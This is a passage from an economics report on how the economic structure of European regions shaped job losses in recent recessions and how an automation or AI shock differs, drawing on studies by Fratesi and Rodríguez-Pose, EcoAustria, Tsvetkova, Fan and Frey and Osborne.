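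Fratesi and Rodríguez-Pose identified sheltered regions by their employment growth from 1995 to 2007. They calculated how far each region's growth was above or below the national average in good years (EXP) and in slow years (REC), then subtracted REC from EXP to get an index. A region that beat the national average by 1 point in good years and fell 1 point short in slow years has an index of 2, which makes it open. A region with the opposite pattern has an index of −2 and is sheltered.

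The index measures how a region's economy moves with the national economy, so its results can differ from a region's reputation. Northern Italy came out as sheltered and most of the south as open, although many people regard southern Italy as the classic sheltered economy.

They then grouped 252 regions by shelter and by earlier employment growth.

| Type of region | Number | Employment change, 2008–12 (%) | Difference from national average (points) |
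|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered, strong growth before the crisis | 71 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Sheltered, weak growth | 70 | −4.5 | −1.6 |
| Open, strong growth | 54 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| Open, weak growth | 57 | −3.4 | −0.7 |

Earlier growth made more difference than shelter. Regions that had gained jobs quickly before 2008 lost fewer afterwards, whether they were sheltered or open.

The statistical model is harder to interpret. The index had a significant negative coefficient, and Fratesi and Rodríguez-Pose conclude that sheltered regions lost more jobs than similar open ones. But a high index means an open region, so a negative coefficient should mean that open regions lost more. Their other results support this. When they replaced the index with its two parts, regions that had done well in slow years before 2008 did better in the crisis, while growth in good years made no significant difference. Sheltered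 regions therefore probably lost slightly fewer jobs than similar open ones by 2012. In a separate analysis of the fifteen older EU members, the index had no significant effect.

### Job losses that the unemployment rate misses

Fratesi and Rodríguez-Pose measured employment because people who stop looking for work or move away drop out of a region's unemployment rate, which can hide much of the damage after a large shock. Suppose a region has 100,000 active people and 92,000 jobs, so that its unemployment rate is 8%. If it loses a tenth of its jobs, or 9,200, and everyone stays and looks for work, the rate rises to 17.2%. If 5,000 of the unemployed move away or stop looking, the rate rises only to 12.8%, about half the increase for the same loss of jobs.

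After 2008, many young people from southern Europe left for countries with more jobs, while in Italy people who withdrew from the labour force kept the unemployment rate down. Marelli and colleagues found smaller rises in unemployment in regions where more of the unemployed had already been out of work for a year or longer. They suggest that people in such places give up looking for work sooner. They also cite research on countries preparing to join the EU, which found that workers responded to local shocks much more by entering or leaving the labour force than by moving.

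This matters for testing the four views because people may be more likely to leave a specialised region, where there are few other employers. Unemployment would then understate the harm that specialisation does. The results for manufacturing fit this possibility. After removing geographical patterns, Marelli and colleagues found that employment growth between 2007 and 2010 was about 2 percentage points lower for every extra 10 percentage points in manufacturing's share of jobs, but unemployment did not rise more in regions with more manufacturing. Some workers who lost their jobs may have retired early or moved away.

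Construction showed the opposite pattern in the same model, with higher unemployment but no significant loss of employment. Marelli and colleagues think this is because many builders had worked off the books, so they were missing from the employment figures during the boom but were counted as unemployed when the work ended.

### What 250 regions can and cannot show

Most studies of the crisis are cross-sections, which compare many regions over one period and check which earlier characteristics go with better or worse outcomes. Crescenzi and colleagues state that their results do not show causes.

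One problem is that regions of the same country are not independent pieces of evidence. If n regions are spread evenly over countries with m regions each, and results within a country have a correlation of ρ, they give about as much information on national factors as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

unrelated regions. With 254 regions in 27 countries, m is about 9.4. If ρ is 0.8, the formula gives about 33. A link between the current account and regional output therefore rests on 27 countries, not 254 regions. Crescenzi and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if each region were separate evidence, so the margins for national factors are probably too narrow.

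Fratesi and Rodríguez-Pose tried many variables, including several measures of specialisation, and kept only some, partly based on which were significant. This is common practice, but it makes the remaining results look stronger than they are. If someone tests 20 characteristics that have no real effect, one will on average look significant at the usual 5% level.

An instrumental variable can sometimes help to establish a cause. It has to affect the suspected cause and influence the outcome only through it. For the older EU members, Fratesi and Rodríguez-Pose used whether a region had become Christian by AD 600, because modern employment cannot have affected early Christianity. But early Christian regions were often former Roman provinces, which may differ from other regions in their cities, trade and institutions, even within one country. Any of these differences could affect jobs directly,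 so the instrument doesn't establish the cause.

The remaining problem is that all these studies cover the same recession, and adding more regions would not solve it. That recession began with housing and banks, so regions that depended on construction were in trouble from the start. In a recession that began with a collapse in tourism or exports, the same regions might have done better than average.

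## Does a varied economy also recover faster, and in every recession?

The portfolio model gives a reason why a varied region might lose less when a recession starts, but it does not cover the years that follow. Some economists now think that the variety that limits the initial loss also slows the recovery. Their evidence comes mainly from output after 2008, so it needs checking against data on jobs and on recessions with other causes.

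### Depth, rebound and duration after 2008

*From Shock to Recovery* (Schwarzbauer, Gillesberger and Perschke, 2026), a paper from the Austrian research institute EcoAustria, follows 168 NUTS 2 regions whose output fell in 2009. It measures the depth of the recession as the percentage change in output in 2009, the rebound as the change in 2010, and the duration as the number of years until output passed its pre-crisis level. Output is real gross value added, which is roughly GDP without taxes and subsidies on products, so none of the results is direct evidence about unemployment.

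Their index of diversity is 1 minus the Herfindahl index, so a higher value means more variety. They calculated it for three things:

- the sectors that make up a region's output (domestic variety)
- the places that buy its exports (gross export variety)
- the places where the value it adds finally ends up (value-added export variety)

The last two can differ a lot. Suppose a region sells €100 million of engines to German carmakers and spends €40 million of that on imported parts. Half of the cars go to buyers in Germany, 30% to China and 20% to the United States. If each country counts as one destination, the region's gross exports all go to Germany and their diversity is 0. The €60 million that the region added ends up in all three countries, so its diversity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. Schwarzbauer and colleagues traced these chains with a table of purchases between European regions.

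They then estimated three equations, in which D stands for the diversity measures and X for the region's other characteristics:

depth = a₁ + b₁D + c₁X + error,

rebound = a₂ + b₂D + c₂X + d₂ · depth + error,

log(expected duration) = a₃ + b₃D + c₃X + d₃ · depth + e₃ · rebound.

Depth is negative when output falls, so a positive coefficient in the first equation means a smaller loss. The third equation uses a logarithm because duration is a count of years, so its coefficients give proportional changes. The table shows the main estimates from the version that includes trade between regions of the same country. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

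| | Depth | Rebound | Duration (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic variety | 26.87* | 11.96 | 4.48* |
| Value-added export variety | 10.16 | 1.27 | −0.56 |
| Gross export variety | −0.67 | 0.95 | −0.84 |
| Industry's share of output | −19.35* | 25.01* | 2.08 |
| Patents per head | 4,778 | 9,172* | −2,800* |
| Depth | | −0.27* | −0.14* |
| Rebound | | | −0.16* |

The coefficient of 26.87 looks large because it describes a move from 0 to 1 on the index, while domestic variety ranges only from 0.71 to 0.87 across regions, and half of them are between 0.82 and 0.85. If a typical varied region scores 0.85 and a typical specialised one 0.82, the difference in depth is 0.03 × 26.87, or about 0.8 percentage points of output, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 1.5 points. The equation typically misses a region's actual result by 2.7 points, so variety explains a small part of what happened.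 A region with 10 points more of its output in industry lost 1.9 points more output, which is more than twice the difference from variety.

The variety of a region's export customers mattered less. Gross export variety had no significant effect on the depth of the downturn. Value-added export variety had clearer links in a second version limited to trade across national borders, with a weakly significant link to smaller losses and a stronger one to a faster rebound.

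Industrial regions rebounded in 2010, when each extra 10 percentage points in industry's share of output was associated with 2.5 points more growth. An extra 100 patents per million inhabitants was associated with about 0.9 points more growth and a recovery about a quarter shorter. Domestic variety had no significant association with the rebound, but it was associated with a longer recovery. The estimate in the table implies that the typical varied region took 5.7 years to recover, 14% longer than the 5 years for the typical specialised region.

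Schwarzbauer and colleagues conclude that regions face a trade-off, since variety softens the fall and may slow the return. But the 14% comes from an equation that holds depth and rebound constant. It compares a varied and a specialised region that lost the same output and rebounded equally in 2010, whereas the study's first result is that varied regions lost less. Following the 0.03 difference in variety through all three equations gives

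4.48 × 0.03 − 0.14 × 0.81 − 0.16 × 0.14 = 0.13 − 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.00.

The first term is the direct effect on the logarithm of duration, the second is the effect of the smaller loss (0.81 points), and the third is the effect of a slightly larger rebound (0.14 points). The varied region therefore gets back to its old level at about the same time as the specialised one. Its recovery is only slightly longer in the version limited to cross-border trade (3%) or when the insignificant effect of variety on the rebound is left out (6%).

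By the same calculation, a region with 10 points more industry lost 1.9 points more in 2009 and gained about 3 points more in 2010, which left it slightly ahead by the end of that year. But it took as long as other regions to recover fully, so the estimates do not show that industrial specialisation shortened the recovery.

A more basic weakness is that the three equations contain no country dummies, which mattered so much in other studies of 2008. Schwarzbauer and colleagues did allow for neighbouring regions in a separate model. A region's output moved with that of its neighbours in the same country but not significantly with that of neighbours across a border. They interpret this as spillovers that stop at national borders, but national credit conditions and government budgets would produce the same pattern if they were driving both neighbours. In this model, domestic variety still went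 with smaller losses and also with a slightly stronger rebound, though the latter was significant only at the 10% level. These results don't suggest a trade-off between smaller losses and a stronger recovery.

Giendl and Schwarzbauer (2026), in *The role of regional economic diversity in shaping economic resilience*, extended the question to COVID-19. In both crises, economic activity fell less in more varied regions. Their recoveries were weaker in the short term and took longer, but a weak rebound after a small fall is hardly a disadvantage. For example, a region that loses 3% and then grows by 1% is at 98% of its old level, while one that loses 7% and then grows by 4% is at 96.7%.

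Mustra, Simundic and Kulis (2023), in *Effects of Smart Specialisation on Regional Labour Resilience*, sorted EU regions into four groups by how their employment held up in 2007–09 and grew afterwards, relative to the EU as a whole. Regions that scored well on "smart specialisation", an EU policy of concentrating research money on a region's existing strengths, were more likely to be in the best group, which had small job losses and a fast recovery. The score is based on indicators such as public research spending and the share of small firms that innovate, rather than on how specialised a region is, so the finding fits better with the EcoAustria result on patents.

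### Employment in four recessions

A region's loss of output in a recession can be a poor guide to its loss of jobs. In the EcoAustria study, regions with higher output per hour tended to lose more output in 2009. *Forty years of productivity and labour market resilience in European regions*, by Alexandra Tsvetkova, shows that more productive regions lost fewer jobs. It covers some 700 to 850 NUTS 3 regions, the tier below NUTS 2, in the recessions of 1992–93, 2008–09, 2012 and 2020. Its model includes country dummies, so it compares regions within the same country.

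The table gives the difference in employment growth during each recession, in percentage points, for a region with the characteristic in the first column. A positive number means the region did better. Asterisks again mark significance at the 5% level.

| Characteristic | 1992–93 | 2008–09 | 2012 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 more output per worker | +0.5* | +0.4* | +0.5* | −0.1* |
| 10 points more jobs in industry | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2* | +0.1 |
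| 10 points more jobs in construction | −0.9 | +0.6 | +1.6* | −0.1 |
| 10 points more jobs in trade, transport, hospitality and IT | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3* | 0.0 |

In the first three recessions, productivity was worth about half a point for every €10,000. In the pandemic, productive regions did very slightly worse.

The concentration of a region's jobs in a few sectors, measured by a Herfindahl index, had no significant effect on job losses in any of the four recessions. This is the most direct evidence against a general benefit from variety, but the test could easily miss such a benefit. The model already includes the shares of the main sectors, so an index calculated from similar broad sectors can explain little more.

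The jobs figures also don't show that varied regions recover more slowly. After the 1992–93 recession, regions with concentrated economies were less likely to regain their old level of employment, and after the next two recessions concentration made no significant difference. A 2018 study of American cities by Doran and Fingleton, cited by Tsvetkova, does support the trade-off. It found that concentration worsened job losses in 2008–09 but helped the recovery afterwards.

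### Each recession hits different industries

The signs in the table change because the recessions had different causes. In the early 1990s, interest rates rose after German reunification, and a currency crisis forced Britain and Italy out of Europe's exchange rate system. Manufacturers also faced new competitors in eastern Europe and Asia. The 2008–09 recession centred on housing, banks and world trade, so builders and exporting factories suffered.

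The 2012 recession grew out of government debt. Borrowing costs rose in Greece, Portugal, Spain, Ireland and Italy, and governments in trouble cut spending. Industrial regions did relatively well, which Tsvetkova attributes partly to customers outside the euro area. Construction's figure for 2012 is large and positive, probably because the regions that still had many builders in 2011 were mostly ones that had escaped the housing bust. Gentili (2022), in *Asymmetric responses to shocks*, studied 150 euro area regions and found that both the mix of industries and the degree of specialisation influenced how labour markets reacted to the 2008 and 2011–12 crises. Gentili adds that national austerity may have widened the gaps between regions.

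In 2020 governments closed hotels, restaurants, shops and theatres. An ESPON study of regions and cities, reported by ANSA (2022), found that places heavily reliant on tourism, such as Barcelona, had some of the largest losses. Meinen, Serafini and Papagalli, in *Regional economic impact of Covid-19*, looked at the first wave in the four largest euro area economies. They found that the spread of infections alone could not explain which regional labour markets suffered, and that a region's economic structure was a significant factor. Tsvetkova's figures show no effect for 2020 in the sector that includes hospitality, but that sector also includes supermarkets and software firms, which lockdowns did not close.

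The European Commission (2021) observed that the pandemic often produced bigger differences within countries than between them. After 2008, by contrast, a region's country explained most of its result. A country's institutions and public finances matter less when the shock is a ban on restaurant dining.

Some regions had one of their country's best results in one recession and its worst in another. The Austrian ski region of Tiroler Oberland had one of the country's three best employment results in 2008–09, a gain of 3.1%, and the country's worst in 2020. Ibiza and Formentera had Spain's best result in 2012 and its worst in 2020, when employment growth was 22 points below its earlier trend. Across all regions, the correlation between employment growth in one recession and another was between 0.06 and 0.33. A region's result in one recession therefore accounts for at most about a tenth of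 the differences in another (0.33 squared is 0.11).

Değerli Çifçi and Duran (2025), in *The Spatial Patterns of Regional Employment in Europe*, reached the same conclusion for 202 NUTS 2 regions. They compared regional rankings by employment in 2008–10, 2011–13 and 2019–20 and found only weak correlations between the three periods. Southern European regions, however, were the most consistently fragile. The south had a building boom in Spain, several governments in debt and a great deal of tourism, so each crisis could damage some part of its economy. Weak institutions or low productivity could also explain the pattern, and three crises are too few to tell these explanations apart.

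These results rule out simple advice about which industries to have. A region that moved out of construction and into tourism after 2008 would have been hit hard in 2020. There may still be a case for variety, because nobody knows which industry the next recession will hit. Suppose there are four recessions, and each destroys a fifth of the jobs in a different one of four industries. A region with a quarter of its jobs in each industry loses 5% every time. A region with only one industry loses 20% once and nothing in the other three. Both lose 5% on average. Variety helps in this example only if one loss of 20% does more damage than four losses of 5%, which depends on whether regions recover from large losses.

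### When a temporary loss becomes permanent

Economists call the lasting effect of a temporary shock hysteresis. People who are out of work for a long time can lose skills and contacts, and employers can become reluctant to hire them. Workers who kept their jobs may negotiate wages too high for the rest to be hired back. Firms may also cut investment in the slump and never make up for it, which leaves fewer jobs.

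Because of the first mechanism, a slow start to a recovery can raise unemployment for years. Suppose that 10% of newly unemployed people find work each month during their first year without a job, and only 3% a month after that. Of 1,000 people laid off together, 282 are still unemployed after a year and 136 after three years. If weak hiring halves the first-year rate to 5%, the figures are 540 and 260. Almost twice as many people are still out of work after three years, even though the monthly rate in the second and third years is the same. A region that recovers slowly could therefore end up with more long-term unemployment than one that fell further but recovered quickly.

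When the next recession began, 18% of regions had not regained the employment they had before 1992–93. The share was 26% after the recessions of 2008–09 and 2012, which Tsvetkova treats as one for this purpose. Regions that did recover typically took four or five years. Some places therefore entered the pandemic before they had recovered from the financial crisis, as OECD's *What future(s) for local economies* also notes.

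Tsvetkova also compared the three regions in each country that lost the largest share of their jobs with the three that did best. Before the recessions of 1992–93 and 2008–09, the regions that would go on to do worst had more jobs per inhabitant than those that would do best. They fell behind during each recession and stayed behind through the end of the data. The weakest regions caught up somewhat after 2012, but a sizeable gap remained until the pandemic.

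This comparison exaggerates the role of recessions, because regions picked for having had a terrible year will look worse afterwards than before, whatever caused the bad year. Tsvetkova repeated the comparison for two invented recessions in ordinary years and found gaps that were only slightly smaller. So a region that loses many jobs at once often fails to get them back, whether it lost them in a recession or because a steelworks closed in a boom year.

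That indirectly supports variety in the example of the four industries, because a single large loss is the kind that lasts. But Tsvetkova did not test whether the regions with the largest losses were specialised, and her results for concentration were mostly insignificant.

Lasting job losses also may not show up as lasting unemployment, because the rate leaves out people who move away or stop looking for work. Emigration accounts for part of the fall in Latvia's unemployment by 2013. In Dytiki Makedonia, by contrast, unemployment was still very high a decade after the crisis began. Greece's slump lasted for years, so workers there had little chance of being rehired within a year of losing their jobs. In the pandemic, short-time work kept many people employed at closed hotels and restaurants, and waiters who did not look for work because every restaurant was shut did not count as unemployed.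 The unemployment rate is therefore a poor measure of how much work a region lost in 2020 in particular.

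## How an automation shock differs from a recession

Some of the jobs lost in a recession never come back. Jobs taken over by a machine or a program usually don't, and the people who did them need a different job. The recession of 2008–09 is a good guide to how robots and AI will affect regions only if what protected regions from a temporary slump also protects them from a lasting loss of certain kinds of work.

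### What falls, where, and for how long

The German factory that lost a fifth of its orders put everyone on a four-day week, and the employment agency paid €240,000 a month until the orders returned. If robots had taken over that fifth of the work instead, the factory would never have needed the fifth day again. The payments would have had no end date, and short-time work would only have postponed the dismissals.

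The two shocks also affect different people, because a recession spreads mainly through sectors and automation mainly through occupations. When a carmaker sells fewer cars, it needs fewer welders, accountants and cleaners. When it buys better accounting software, it needs fewer accountants but sells as many cars as before. Hospitals, banks and town halls can buy the same software, although a recession may hardly affect the hospitals.

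Output falls in a recession but usually rises with automation, because firms automate to produce more or to produce the same amount more cheaply. Studies of output are therefore of limited use for understanding automation. The EcoAustria study of 2009 included only regions whose output fell, so it might have excluded a region whose insurers had replaced half their clerks with software.

Automation can also raise unemployment without causing any dismissals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), a note for the US Congress, lists fewer openings for new entrants as a concern alongside the displacement of current workers. In the earlier example of monthly job flows, unemployment settled at 4.8% when 20% of the unemployed found work each month. If employers hire less, so that only 15% find work each month, it settles at 6.3% even with no extra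 dismissals. Much of the increase would fall on school-leavers, though young people who stayed in education instead of looking for work would not count as unemployed.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the usual framework for analysing automation. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. A new technology moves some tasks from people to machines, which is the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, so customers may buy more and employers may need more people for the remaining tasks. It can also create new tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of jobs can rise or fall depending on which of these effects is larger.

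Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who handle claims, and AI takes over 40% of their work. The insurer then needs 60 clerks for the same number of claims. If it uses part of the saving to lower premiums and sells 10% more policies, it needs 66. If 12 people also have to check the system's decisions and deal with appeals, the total is 78. To keep all 100 clerks without the new tasks, the insurer would have to sell two thirds more policies, which is unlikely because few people want more than one policy for the same home.

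The same effects appear in an equation that Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, uses for American occupations. Leaving out a general productivity term that affects all occupations alike, employment L in occupation o is

Lₒ = y · αₒ / wₒ^σ,

where y is total output, αₒ is the share of tasks that people do, wₒ is the wage and σ measures how easily employers can replace one occupation's work with another's. Displacement lowers α, new tasks raise it, and cheaper production raises y. With wages unchanged, a 40% fall in α and a 10% rise in y leave 0.6 × 1.1 = 66% of the jobs, as in the insurer's case.

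The effect on a region depends on where jobs and spending are lost or gained. The 40 lost jobs are all in the town with the claims office. The policyholders who pay less live all over the country and spend most of the saving near home, and the insurer might put the 12 new checkers in the capital. A technology could therefore create jobs nationally and still raise unemployment in that town for years.

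American evidence shows that a new technology's effect on workers depends on whether it replaces them or helps them. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) separates the two kinds of invention by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks. Exposure to inventions that replace workers reduced earnings in both blue- and white-collar jobs. Exposure to inventions that help workers raised the total pay of the affected groups, mainly because employers hired more people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the examples of self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilots, which make pilots more valuable.

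### Measuring a region's exposure

Researchers usually estimate a region's exposure by giving each occupation a score for how much of its work a technology could do. If s_ro is the share of region r's jobs in occupation o and xₒ is the score of that occupation, then

exposureᵣ = Σₒ s_ro · xₒ.

The formula does not include industries, so two regions with the same industries can have different exposure. The table compares two invented regions. One has many back offices that handle paperwork for firms elsewhere, while in the other the same sectors mostly employ people who deal with goods or customers. All figures are percentages of the region's total jobs.

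| Sector | Jobs in both regions | Clerical jobs, back-office region | Clerical jobs, front-line region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Finance and business services | 30 | 14 | 5 |
| Trade and hospitality | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Public services and health | 25 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 10 |

The Herfindahl index is 0.255 in both regions. Suppose that AI could do 60% of clerical work, 40% of professional work and 10% of everything else, and that professionals have 25% of the jobs in each region. Exposure is then

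- back-office region: 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.325
- front-line region: 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.225

If every sector lost 5% of its jobs in a recession, both regions would lose 5%. If AI eliminated one clerical job in five, the back-office region would lose 6% of its jobs and the front-line region 2%. Their unemployment rates would then rise from 6% to 11.6% and 7.9%, assuming that everyone who lost a job looked for another.

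Two towns can both specialise in insurance, but one may have the claims department and the other the sales staff. More detailed industry data would not necessarily show this difference.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most exposure scores measure whether a technology could do a task, and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt it. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the jobs in an occupation will disappear, or that everyone will keep their job and spend half their time on something else. The scores also leave out new jobs, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that tries to predict new occupations systematically.

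The scores can also understate the danger to some occupations. If AI replaces many clerks and they apply for jobs as receptionists, receptionists face more competition even if AI can do little of their work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore suggest that an occupation with close links to highly exposed ones may have a higher net exposure than its score.

### Spreading the risk

In the portfolio model, variety helps because shocks to different industries partly cancel out. If every sector employs clerks and buys the same software, the shocks are highly correlated and variety offers little protection. Some protection would remain, because a bank has more clerical work to automate than a hotel.

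Jobs lost to automation also mostly do not return. A region may gain care jobs as it loses clerical ones, but it cannot count on the clerical jobs coming back in time to offset the next loss.

A Herfindahl index of occupations would not solve the problem. With three groups of occupations (clerical, professional and other), the index is 0.36 in the back-office region and 0.50 in the front-line region. The back-office region has the more even spread of occupations but is more exposed, because the front-line region's jobs are concentrated in work that AI cannot easily do. A region's exposure depends more on which occupations it has than on how many, just as the fourth view holds for industries.

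Simon's argument about vacancies is also much weaker for an automation shock. An accountant whose factory closes in a recession can apply to a hospital. If accounting software spreads, the hospital also needs fewer accountants, and the accountant has to change occupation as well as industry.

A diversified economy would still limit the size of any single loss. A town where one claims office provides half the jobs could lose much of its employment within a year or two, and large, sudden losses often last.

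### Related jobs under the same threat

Fan's study is the strongest reason to doubt that related jobs nearby will protect people from AI. It measures how similar 306 American occupations are by the mix of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills each one needs. To measure exposure, Fan asked ChatGPT whether machines and ordinary software could do each of 19,200 tasks without human help, and whether generative AI could. ChatGPT classified about 6,000 of them, nearly a third, as tasks generative AI could do.

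Ordinary automation mostly affects manual work and AI mostly affects cognitive work. Exposure to each was highest among groups of similar occupations. An assembly worker could most easily switch to construction or welding, but these jobs are also exposed to automation. A data analyst could become a financial analyst or a market researcher, and AI can do much of that work too. Management would be safer for the analyst, but it requires a different mix of skills.

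Fan then estimated how easily people move between occupations, using changes in American pay and employment between 1980 and 2000. In a standard model that treats all moves as equally easy, an occupation's employment rises by about 3.1% if its pay rises by 1% relative to the others. When Fan allowed similar occupations to be closer substitutes, the figure was 1.1% for moves between occupations that use different kinds of skill. For moves within one kind, it was 4.8% for cognitive work, 4.4% for interpersonal work and 2.1% for manual work.

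These figures determine how much of a shock reaches wages. If θ is the response of employment to pay, the share of the shock that reaches wages is

σ / (σ + θ).

Fan takes σ = 1.34 from earlier research. In the standard model, the fall in pay when workers can change occupation is therefore 1.34 / (1.34 + 3.12) = 30% of what it would be if nobody could leave. Once Fan accounts for the similarity of the affected occupations, this share ranges from 20% to 50%, and it is 40–45% for production workers facing automation. If pay would fall by 30% with nobody able to leave, it falls by 9% in the standard model and by 13.5% at a share of 45%.

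If automation cuts an occupation's pay by about a third, workers who change occupation recover about 20% of the loss, or about 27% if the cause is AI, compared with 30% in the standard model. Cognitive workers recover more because their skills transfer more easily. Moves between occupations absorbed about two thirds of the change in demand caused by automation since 1985. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, the change would be faster, and moves would at first absorb less than a third of it.

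The effects of Chinese import competition and population ageing were less concentrated among similar occupations than those of automation, so affected workers had more occupations they could move to. Recessions may be more like these shocks than like automation, though Fan did not test recessions.

Fan's AI estimates rely on the strong assumption that AI lowers pay as much per unit of exposure as earlier automation did, and on ChatGPT's judgements, which may be wrong. The study also measures wages and occupations but not unemployment. In the model, pay falls until enough people have moved, but European collective agreements often prevent such pay cuts. On Fan's average estimate for automation (θ of about 2.45), a technology that reduces demand for an occupation by 20% at unchanged pay would reduce employment in it by about 13% if pay could fall and by the full 20% if it could not. The same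 technology could therefore cause lower wages in the United States and more unemployment in Europe.

Related jobs can still be better than unrelated ones. In the earlier example of a closed car-parts plant, 1,000 dismissed workers had 75 suitable vacancies a month in a region with related industries and 15 in a region without them. If the related employers install the same machines, halve their hiring and dismiss another 1,000 people, there are about 37 vacancies for 2,000 people, or 19 for every 1,000. That is still slightly more than the 15 in the other region, but most of the advantage has gone.

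A measure suited to automation would count only related jobs that are fairly safe from automation. The studies of French zones and European patents did not do this, so a region could score well on their measures because it has many accountants, bookkeepers and payroll clerks.

### Complex work and rare skills

The argument that complexity protects jobs depends partly on firms keeping engineers who are short of work because they expect the slump to end. If software permanently does half of an engineer's job, waiting only adds to the firm's costs, and it will eventually employ fewer engineers or find them other work. Having few competitors also protects jobs less after automation. In a recession it lets a firm hold its price, but after automation the firm can keep the savings as profit instead of cutting prices, so sales may not grow enough to save jobs.

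Complex regions may also be more exposed to AI than simple ones. Fan's scores give the share of tasks in each occupation that AI could do without human help.

| Occupation | AI | Robots, machines and ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Electrical engineers | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Chief executives | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Textile machine operators | 0.02 | 0.51 |

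A textile region would be more exposed to robots, while a region with many engineers would be more exposed to AI. Technology can also make a skill less rare. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that when a technology lets more people do expert work, pay may fall because more applicants are qualified, even if employment grows. The complexity index would not show this in advance, because it reflects how few places could do the work in the past.

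Complexity may still help regions create new work, because a complex region's advantage in entering new activities does not depend on the old jobs coming back. Evidence on individual workers gives this some support. In *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026) studied about 2.4 million American LinkedIn users, measuring how specialised each person's skills were in 2020–22 and how many fields they covered. Among equally specialised people, those with the broadest skills were more likely to learn new skills, win promotion and move to occupations less exposed to AI in 2023–25.

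A radiologist who has also learned hospital management has this combination of depth and breadth. The study does not prove that breadth caused the moves, since ambitious people may both learn more and change jobs more. Skills on LinkedIn are also self-reported, and manual workers are less likely to have a profile. But if the result holds, a region's capacity to adapt depends on how skills combine within individuals, which neither the Herfindahl index nor the complexity index measures.

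### Automation during recessions

The best argument for applying the recession evidence to automation is that the two shocks often happen together. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2020) found that nearly all American job losses in routine occupations, such as clerical and assembly work, occurred during economic downturns. These occupations also accounted for employment recovering more slowly than output after recent recessions.

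One explanation is that installing new technology disrupts production, and a firm loses least from this when it has few orders. In Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model in *Shortrun Pain, Longrun Gain*, firms therefore adopt new technology in recessions, and workers also tend to learn new skills then. This makes recessions deeper during periods of technological change.

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, studied job advertisements and found that employers raised their skill requirements more in American metropolitan areas that the Great Recession had hit harder. The difference was largest in routine office occupations and lasted until at least the end of 2015. The harder-hit areas also had more capital investment. Hershbein and Kahn consider it unlikely that the results arose simply because employers with many applicants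 became more selective.

If a severe recession speeds up automation, anything that makes the recession milder should also reduce automation. The rise in unemployment after 2008 would then already include some of the jobs lost to technology, and a diversified economy that softened the recession would have protected people from both kinds of job loss. Hershbein and Kahn, quoted by the Upjohn Institute in *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, add that sudden change is harder on workers than gradual change because many people's skills lose value at once. Even delaying automation would therefore help workers somewhat.

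But a milder recession may only delay job losses from automation. Suppose automation removes 5% of jobs in each of two regions, within a single recession year in the first and at 1% a year over five years in the second. The second region would look more resistant in a study of the recession, although both lose the same share of jobs. The lasting gap in skill requirements suggests that areas with milder recessions did not catch up quickly, but job advertisements do not show how many jobs eventually disappeared.

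The overlap is also a poor guide to recovery, since the jobs that did not return were the routine ones. Even if variety across sectors made a recession milder, employers would then automate jobs in particular occupations, so a region's share of clerical or assembly work would still affect how many jobs it lost.

Employers may not wait for a recession to adopt AI either, because an office can start using a new program with much less disruption than rebuilding a production line, which stops work for weeks. Fan cites a 2025 American study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after the technology became widespread. The United States was not in recession during those years.

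Finally, both empirical studies of automation in recessions use American data. A firm trying to hold on to its staff, as many German employers were in 2009, has less reason to replace them with machines. Some of the automation that took place in America during the recession may therefore have come later in Germany, when unemployment was falling and retirements could absorb some of the job losses. If so, the rise in European unemployment in 2009 includes fewer jobs lost to technology than the American rise does.

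## Robots and computerisation in European regions

European employers have been automating work for decades. The number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in Europe quadrupled between 2000 and 2017, according to *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022). Some researchers have used automation-risk scores for occupations to predict which regions have the most jobs at risk. Others have measured what happened to jobs as robots spread. Diversified regions look safer in the predictions, but the predictions cannot show that diversity protects workers, and research on actual jobs has hardly tested whether it does.

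### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

Many predictions of automation in European regions draw on *The Future of Employment* (2017), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They gave machine-learning experts detailed descriptions of the tasks in 70 American occupations, and the experts marked each occupation as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used O*NET, an American government database of job requirements, to look up nine characteristics of these occupations that they thought would hinder automation, such as finger dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, persuasion and caring for others. An algorithm estimated how these characteristics were related to the experts' ratings and calculated a probability of automation for 702 occupations, which cover 97% of American workers.

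Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of computerisation was above 0.7, and 47% of American jobs were in such occupations. Their scores, like most exposure scores, ignore whether employers would find the machines worth buying. They also treat everyone in an occupation alike, so a bookkeeper who spends half the day advising clients counts the same as one who only enters figures. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) allowed for these differences and put the share of automatable jobs at 9% on average in 21 OECD countries, as Burzynski, Machado and Martin (2023) recount in *Digital transformation, demographic changes and labour markets*. Today's AI has also made it doubtful that originality and persuasion are safe from machines.

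### Variety and predicted risk

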